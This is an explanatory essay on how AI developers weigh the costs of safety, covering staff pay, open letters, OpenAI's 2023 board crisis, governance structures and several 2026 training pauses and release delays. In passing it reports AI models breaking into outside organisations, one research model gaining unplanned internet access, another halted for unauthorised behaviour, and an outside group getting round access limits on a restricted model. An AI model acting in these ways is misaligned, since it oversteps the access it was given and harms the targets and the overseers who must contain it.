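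Rotblat's belief about Germany turned out to be wrong. By 1944 he could see that Germany was unlikely to finish first, because the bomb was taking the Americans so long. He recalls in the profile *Joseph Rotblat* that he kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

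Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed. According to *Rotblat Account*, they most often explained this by saying they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it. He published this 40 years later, partly from memory of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common each motive was, but it does show how people can continue dangerous work after their original reason for it has gone. The hope of saving American lives was also altruistic, and may have been sincere.

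Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb. It could hardly influence anyone at the time, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat keep his reason secret, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland. He gained influence later, from outside the project, as a leader of the Pugwash conferences of scientists against nuclear war, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

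The decision was in one respect easier for Rotblat than it would be for an AI developer, because Germany had dropped out of the race and was losing the war, whereas the leading AI companies have rivals close behind. A developer that races for the public's sake would have to stop racing when a rival proved equally careful, or when an enforceable agreement slowed everyone down. It would have to judge for itself when that had happened, while revenue and pressure from shareholders gave it strong reasons to find the rival's safety work inadequate.

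## Who inside an AI company decides whether to pay for safety?

Some of the people who run, work for or own an AI company care about strangers, though the company itself can't. Before the company releases a model, researchers test it and report what they find, and executives decide whether the results are good enough. Directors can replace the executives, and shareholders usually elect the directors. These people differ in how much they care about others and in how much of the cost of safety they would bear.

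A delay that costs $200 million, returns $50 million and spares strangers $1 billion of harm leaves the company $150 million worse off. A sole owner would agree to it only if she valued a stranger's dollar at 15 cents or more. A founder with 3% of the shares would lose $4.5 million, so valuing that dollar at half a cent would be enough. An employee with a millionth of the shares would lose $150, so almost any concern for strangers would be enough.

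A large company therefore probably has many people who would like it to be more careful. But most of them don't decide whether to pay for safety, and those who do depend on everyone else. An executive who delays a release loses little of her own money, but she may lose her job, her best researchers or her funding.

### What staff give up in pay

Employees can help pay for restraint by working for less, as Dewatripont and Tirole pointed out. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) found good evidence that people do this, using pay records for Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They used an online survey of 300 people to rank 95 industries by perceived environmental sustainability, then compared the pay of workers in the top fifth of industries with that of similar workers elsewhere. They matched workers by occupation, region and military enlistment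 test scores, so the main results cover only men.

Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less. In occupations that exist in nearly every industry, the gap was about 13%. Among people who had worked in both kinds of industry, it was about 5%.

Sustainable industries most likely pay less because workers will accept lower wages for work they consider sustainable, although no single test is conclusive. The jobs could also be more pleasant or lead to better ones, but Krueger and colleagues found no sign of shorter hours, and a sizeable pay gap remained after more than ten years with an employer. Within the same industry, people at the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers.

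In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments to test whether people accept less pay from a socially responsible employer. She recruited people for short online jobs and told a random subset about the employer's social responsibility. In one marketplace, those people asked for 44% less pay for the same job. In the other, the average effect was slight, but the best performers did not demand the extra pay they otherwise would have.

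A similar discount could save an AI company a lot of money. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi. If each would otherwise cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), an 8% discount would save $424 million a year, about twice the cost of the delay in the example. But neither study shows that researchers whom several rich companies want to hire would accept lower pay.

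The discount is part of b, the private return to safety, so it gives even a selfish executive a reason to be careful. Staff can also reward precautions that customers never see, because the people who ran a safety test know whether the company rushed it.

### What scarce researchers can demand

Staff probably have more power through the threat to leave than through their willingness to work for less. By its own count, Anthropic earned over $6.6 million per employee in the past year, and a departing researcher may take what they know to a rival.

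Some employees have asked their companies for restraint. After Anthropic refused the US government's terms, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories were asking their employers to turn down business that a rival had just lost, so they had not accepted the argument that refusing is pointless because a competitor will do the work instead.

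A broader letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. All of its 1,134 signatories that day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a company statement (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

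The letter is good evidence that many employees want the industry to be able to slow down. It is much weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices for this, because they were asking for an ability that companies would share, and their own bosses agreed with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better by cooperating. A conditional cooperator would sign such a letter, and so would a selfish employee who thought a disaster might kill her.

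By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further and stop training, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. It said many employees doubted that the strongest models were safe to release, though some thought the problem was fixable. Some also feared that executives would put profit first. Two dozen sources can't show how common each view is, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

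Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this would lose sales, but it could still use the models to build their successors and keep competing. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the public never uses it, and that the company might accept delays "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

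Other employees resigned. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September because he thought the two companies were concentrating on beating each other and not acting responsibly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes similar departures and public warnings in February.

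People who resign over safety give up pay and influence, so resigning is stronger evidence of concern for others than signing a statement is. But resignations may make the company less careful. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a rushed release and ten of those 30 quit, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 22%.

The employees who stay usually own shares, which gives them a reason to oppose delays. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a law review article that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the company's mission. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed their power by using it against a board that was apparently worried about safety.

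### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. The directors seem to have had no duty to investors, whom OpenAI had warned to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter think the directors were also worried about his haste in selling new products. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so they had no chance to weigh its risks beforehand, even though they had legal control of the company.

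Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary, learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before it happened. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Microsoft then said that it would hire Altman and his colleagues for a new AI team.

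On 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman. The board gave in two days later. Only one of its members kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors could legally have let OpenAI collapse, but most of its staff would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. The directors' threat to let the company collapse was a weak safety measure, because carrying it out would have cost investors a fortune and prevented only a little of the harm the directors feared.

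The staff may have trusted Altman, wanted to protect their shares or thought the board was incompetent. A board that wants its staff to make sacrifices for strangers has to tell them what the danger is, but this board mentioned candour and not safety in its public statement. Employees who cared about safety therefore had little reason to take its side.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Mira Murati, reportedly among the company's more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competing companies. The directors clearly failed, but it is less clear that they made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and nobody knows what Altman would have done with a board that never challenged him.

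### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders normally elect a company's directors, can remove them and often pay them partly in shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened this link between shareholders and directors. Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement of its own because it is part of Google, which Alphabet owns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
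|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Public benefit corporation with a separate trust | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company |
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders have the most votes on the rest | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom its two founders have about half the votes |
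| Special powers over safety | A foundation committee can block company actions | The trust can act only through the directors it chooses | None outside normal management |
| Who can overrule the mission's guardians | No investor can, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors | The founders and employees together | There are no guardians |

OpenAI has the strictest written rules. Its charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety or security. However, the foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so the people who should check the company are mostly the same people who oversee its business. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*).

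Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. The directors they chose became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethicist Kingston, who quotes the company's announcement. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board majority normally can.

It is uncertain whether the trustees would use this power to stop a release. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Both may be excellent at managing risk, but they will depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them what a model can do.

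DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence but did not get it, and the talks ended in 2021. An ordinary company can still hold back a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter note that courts let managers of ordinary companies sacrifice some profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest or occasional. Public benefit corporation status matters when the sacrifice is large, obvious and repeated, such as long delays by a company in a close race.

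### What shareholders want

Milton Friedman advised managers to make money and let shareholders do good with it. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied that this works only if shareholders can undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In one of their examples, a shareholder troubled by mass shootings would do better to have Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than to spend her dividends on campaigns for gun control. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and should let shareholders vote on such choices.

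Their argument is stronger for AI disasters, since no dividend could pay to reverse an epidemic. Voting also makes restraint cheap for each shareholder. The investor with a millionth of the shares knows that if the delay wins the vote, she will lose $150 and every other shareholder will pay too.

Selling shares has the opposite effect. Suppose a buyer offers 10% more than the market price and plans to drop the company's precautions. Each small investor knows that her decision won't change whether the takeover succeeds, so she may as well take the money. Hart and Zingales called the result "amoral drift". People in the groups of eight took €10 and let the mice die for much the same reason.

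Investors can also have a selfish reason for caution. A pension fund that owns shares in several AI developers gains nothing when one of them takes customers from another, and it also owns shares in all the businesses that a disaster would ruin. In Gan's model, companies that count one another's losses as their own slow down a great deal. Google competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it, but thezvi reports that those shares are of a class without ordinary votes, so they can't give Google much influence.

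### What the stock market listing changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This makes a hostile takeover very unlikely, but it also means that shareholders who want Anthropic to be more careful than its founders do can't outvote them. The arrangement therefore blocks both the problem Hart and Zingales describe and their remedy.

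The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. From the beginning, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or abolish it. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried thought the shareholders' "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because the trustees would back off before investors used it. According to thezvi, the prospectus lets the founders and employees overrule the trust together. Outside investors therefore matter less than before, and Anthropic's restraint depends more on what its seven founders want.

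Each of those seven kept about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after selling a small part of their holding, Financial Express reports. That stake is worth tens of billions of dollars. They have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge means a delay would cost them less personally. It also gives them an unselfish reason to want a high share price, since a lower price would leave less money for the causes they support.

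Anthropic warned buyers that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities and might lower the value of their shares. Investors who dislike this can sell. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic still announced its training delay 11 days after the listing, so its new shareholders did not prevent at least one costly decision.

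Anthropic can also ignore the share price for a while, because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Its contracts with cloud providers may limit it more than the share price does. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. A six-week delay doesn't threaten those payments, but a pause long enough to stop revenue from growing might.

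The prospectus links that revenue closely to new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

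Staff also have a new reason to keep quiet. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on the day Axios published employees' fears. The timing may be a coincidence, but an employee who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous now risks lowering the value of her colleagues' shares. But once she can sell her own shares, she can better afford to resign.

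### Where protections held and where they gave way

OpenAI's nonprofit came close to losing control of the company in 2025. SoftBank had made new investment conditional on OpenAI replacing its subsidiary, which capped investors' profits, with a company that had no cap. OpenAI proposed to do this and to make the nonprofit an ordinary shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed, insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge. Fried and Reiter also credit them with the charter's rule that safety comes before profit. Investors got the cap removed, but the nonprofit kept control because public officials could block the plan, backing that the directors who dismissed Altman did not have.

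That protection may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general for easier terms.

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, with directors who could override its investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales in Israel by not renewing a licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream. It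 later moved the brand into a separate company, which imposed term limits that removed the board's chair.

Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a serious conflict, and that period showed little about what would happen in one. Anthropic's trust has existed for only about three years, and no public dispute has yet shown whether its directors would block a profitable release that the founders wanted.

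A company can loosen its own safety commitments without an internal fight, because it is free to rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, and the warning signs that would trigger them, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. By then its policy gave general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson responded that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision.

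Even directors who never gave way would protect the public only from their own company's models. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such directors to rush into any profitable business that the others turn down, so they doubt that having such directors at one or two developers would do society much good.

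## When have AI developers held back, and what did it cost them?

Rivals can take business that a more cautious company turns down. After Anthropic refused the US government's terms in early 2026, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic lost a customer, but the military could still get AI from another supplier. The refusal protected the public only if OpenAI's contract also contained limits, and Atlas Daily describes those limits as loose.

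More often, developers have held back a model, stopped a training run or removed an ability from a product. The resulting losses are harder to measure because they are mostly sales and progress that never happened.

### Early cases, when there was little to sell

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but it released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

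The nine-month wait cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, because it had no products, but it annoyed other researchers, who wanted to check the work. The wait protected nobody after August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model. They had used about $50,000 worth of computing time, as Simonite reported in *OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway* (2019). The best self-interested explanation for the wait is that OpenAI wanted publicity. It set up its for-profit subsidiary a month after the announcement, when newspapers around the world had just described its model as too dangerous to release.

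Anthropic may have given up more by delaying the release of its first Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until March 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which had 100 million weekly users within a year. Some of those users might have become Anthropic's customers if Claude had come first, but Anthropic was a new company with too few staff and too little computing power to serve many of them. That shortage is also the strongest self-interested explanation for the delay.

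Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A purely altruistic developer might choose the same moment, because a release speeds up the field less once rivals have shown what is possible.

### Tests and reports that came late

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) reported that safety staff had to squeeze their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the staff had finished testing. A spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI had not cut corners.

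In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company cut months of planned tests to one week to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The suit may yet prove expensive for OpenAI, but it came 15 months after the launch, so a manager trying to beat Google at the time could easily have ignored the risk of being sued.

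Testing times kept shrinking. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3 two years later. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests take less time, so the drop from six months to less than a week exaggerates the loss of care. But they can't replace the two months people needed to find abilities nobody had thought to test for.

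Several developers also released models without first publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that release experimental, and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

Competition is a weak excuse for a late report, because a developer that has already run the tests needs only a few people and a few days to write them up, and can do this while it gets the product ready. This means that c, in the rule from the first section, is tiny. A developer that reports late either put very little weight on letting outsiders check its work or had not finished the tests.

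Disclosure was also uneven in 2026. OpenAI announced on 21 July that one of its models had broken into the AI start-up Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a search of 141,000 of its own test runs showed Claude had broken into three organisations. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

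### Claude Mythos and the price of a lead

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company had the model in February 2026, said in April that it was too dangerous for the public, and kept it from general release until June. In October, Amodei wrote that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

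Selected organisations could use Mythos during the wait to find flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, tried it on more than 50 of its code repositories. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

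The replacement argument was weak here. If no rival had a comparable model, criminals who couldn't get Mythos couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and each month of waiting gave defenders another month to repair their systems. By November, however, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Tech Trenches says that an unauthorised group got around the restriction and into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

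Selfish reasons could also explain much of the delay. A wave of cyberattacks traced to Claude would have brought lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. The selected partners are valuable customers, and news that the model was too powerful for public release was good advertising for the company. But if the company had wanted only publicity, it could have gotten that in April and released the model in May.

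According to The Next Web, the White House later shut down Anthropic's flagship models, a loss the company did not choose.

By August Anthropic had a stronger model, called Model 2 in its risk report, that it had no plans to release. The company was less confident in its assessment of this model's risks than of earlier models' risks, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability. Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, but the company did not commit to pausing internally. An analyst told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that this would probably help Anthropic reach AGI first.

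### Pauses after the break-ins

The discoveries of July 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Anthropic announced on 1 September that it had also paused some training. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.

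The staff time was cheap. At $1 million a year each, the invented figure used earlier, 150 engineers cost $12.5 million a month, less than Anthropic's revenue for two hours in the third quarter. Not building the features they would otherwise have worked on may have cost more, but nobody has published an estimate.

That same week, the two companies moved in opposite directions on product limits. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It would give only trusted testers the model's strongest cyber abilities, and it warned other customers that its safeguards might wrongly block legitimate work. Anthropic, after complaints that its models refused too much, said that its new versions would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions (Axios). Some of that reduction may come from more accurate filters, which can block fewer harmless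 questions without letting more dangerous ones through. Even so, Anthropic was responding to customers who disliked one precaution in the same month that it was accepting costs for another.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed after changing how it contains the models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

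OpenAI's eleven-day pause put it at a disadvantage, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September while OpenAI's best models were idle. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had strong private reasons for both decisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, another would have been much harder to explain to a court or a regulator, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Businesses won't want an assistant that takes unauthorised actions, so halting GPT-6.1 Astra also protected paying customers, as the manufacturers Flammer studied did when they improved their products. The researchers who objected may have been concerned about strangers, but they could have found work elsewhere, so a chief executive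 could have given in to them solely to keep them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's changes of pace but told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. A pause delays a developer whether or not the developer uses the time to make its models safer, so the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it protected the public.

### A Chinese developer removes an ability

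Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a different sort of sacrifice in October when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points) and released a model that was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

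The removal doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's position, as few customers choose a general-purpose model for its hacking ability. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and a month later Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with public weights on one independent index, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It had a selfish reason to do this during training, because a developer can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them or block a criminal who runs the model on his own computers. A determined user can still train the model on the missing material, which lowers D. The case suggests that a developer under heavy competition will remove a dangerous ability when few customers would pay for it.

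### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay from November to January affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require higher standards of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

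Anthropic continued much of its other work. It kept selling its existing models, and it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

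Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the cost, but a rough example shows its scale. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in revenue in six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales. The figure would be lower if smaller-scale research made up some of the lost time, and much higher if customers left for good.

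The delay was well timed because OpenAI had just lost time too. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. He adds that Chinese companies were falling behind as US developers made it harder to copy their models. Both setbacks would reduce how much ground Anthropic lost by waiting. Google was a stronger threat. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Google gained those users before Anthropic's announcement, so the increase doesn't measure what Anthropic lost by delaying, but it does show that customers had an alternative.

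Another of StanislavKrym's readers asks whether the pause is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. A third reader replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

#### How much time did the public gain?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's 42-day delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Its forecasters think that their model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because the company's research continues, and research on better methods brings dangerous capabilities closer even while one large training run is on hold.

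The estimate counts only the benefit of the delay itself. The public gains far more than three days' safety if Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its weights, but almost nothing beyond those three days if the security work fails. The size of D therefore depends mainly on work that outsiders can't inspect.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. It looks like a much smaller sacrifice than six weeks, but it would recur with every such model. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if Anthropic kept to the wait while AI took over more of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of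 nearly all white-collar work by about four. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

This wait affects Anthropic's work on AI that improves AI. thezvi reads the company's prospectus as making that work the core of its business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The company has little to gain from customers by waiting, since they can't see which models its researchers use. Waiting might help it influence lawmakers, since Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer.

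Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the company's offer of 14-day waits absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. How much that would help depends on what people could do with the extra 12 weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic will check even the 14 days, and that the company decides which work counts as safety.

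Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause could become the most costly of the three measures, because it has no end date and the newest models bring in most of the company's revenue. But it could also end within weeks, since Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough.

### Did investors reward the delay?

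Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Reuters linked the rise to Amodei's essay, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. By 12:50 p.m. the gain was 10.5%. The shares closed at $106.45, up $14.57 (15.9%), the Associated Press reports.

Several other things pushed the price up that day. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% and chip companies also gained, according to *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (finanzen.at, 2026) attributes the rise to a rebound in AI shares, after Anthropic's had fallen 26.5% in the four days following its listing. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to an index. MSCI had announced the addition well beforehand, according to *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* (Asianet Newsable), so other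 investors could buy early and sell to the funds.

The most useful comparison is the previous trading day, a Friday, when Anthropic's shares gained about 11% before the essay appeared. The shares could therefore rise this much without any news about safety. The delay was also hardly new information, since the prospectus had mentioned it in October.

Even without these complications, the share price could not have shown what the delay cost. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. A loss of $780 million is 0.05% of that, too small to detect in a share price that moves by 10% or 15% a day. The rise is good evidence that investors did not panic at the announcement, but it is no evidence that caution is profitable.

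### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the late tests and reports, in which developers avoided a safety cost.

| Case | Developer's position | Known cost | Stated reason | Best self-interested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Ahead, with nothing to sell | Nine months' wait and criticism from researchers | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Publicity |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | New, with no product | Perhaps a share of the early chatbot market | Safety research first | Too little computing power to serve the public |
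| Claude Mythos, February–June 2026 | Several months ahead | A large part of that lead | Danger of cyberattacks | Avoiding blame for attacks while serving selected customers |
| Anthropic's training pause, announced September 2026 | Close to OpenAI | Delayed features and about 150 engineers' time | Claude's unauthorised actions | Avoiding lawsuits over further break-ins |
| OpenAI's pause, September–October 2026 | Close to Anthropic, which released a model meanwhile | 11 days of training and evaluation | A model's unplanned internet access | Avoiding another break-in before selling shares |
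| Halt of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The same | A delayed product | Unauthorised behaviour | Keeping customers and researchers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Behind US developers, strong among models with public weights | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Limiting misuse | Few customers wanted the ability |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026–January 2027 | A few months ahead at most | At least six weeks on one training run | Better security and alignment | Protecting its weights from theft |
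| Anthropic's 14-day wait, from November 2026 | The same | Two weeks' use of each new model in capability research | A first step towards a speed limit | Influence over future laws |

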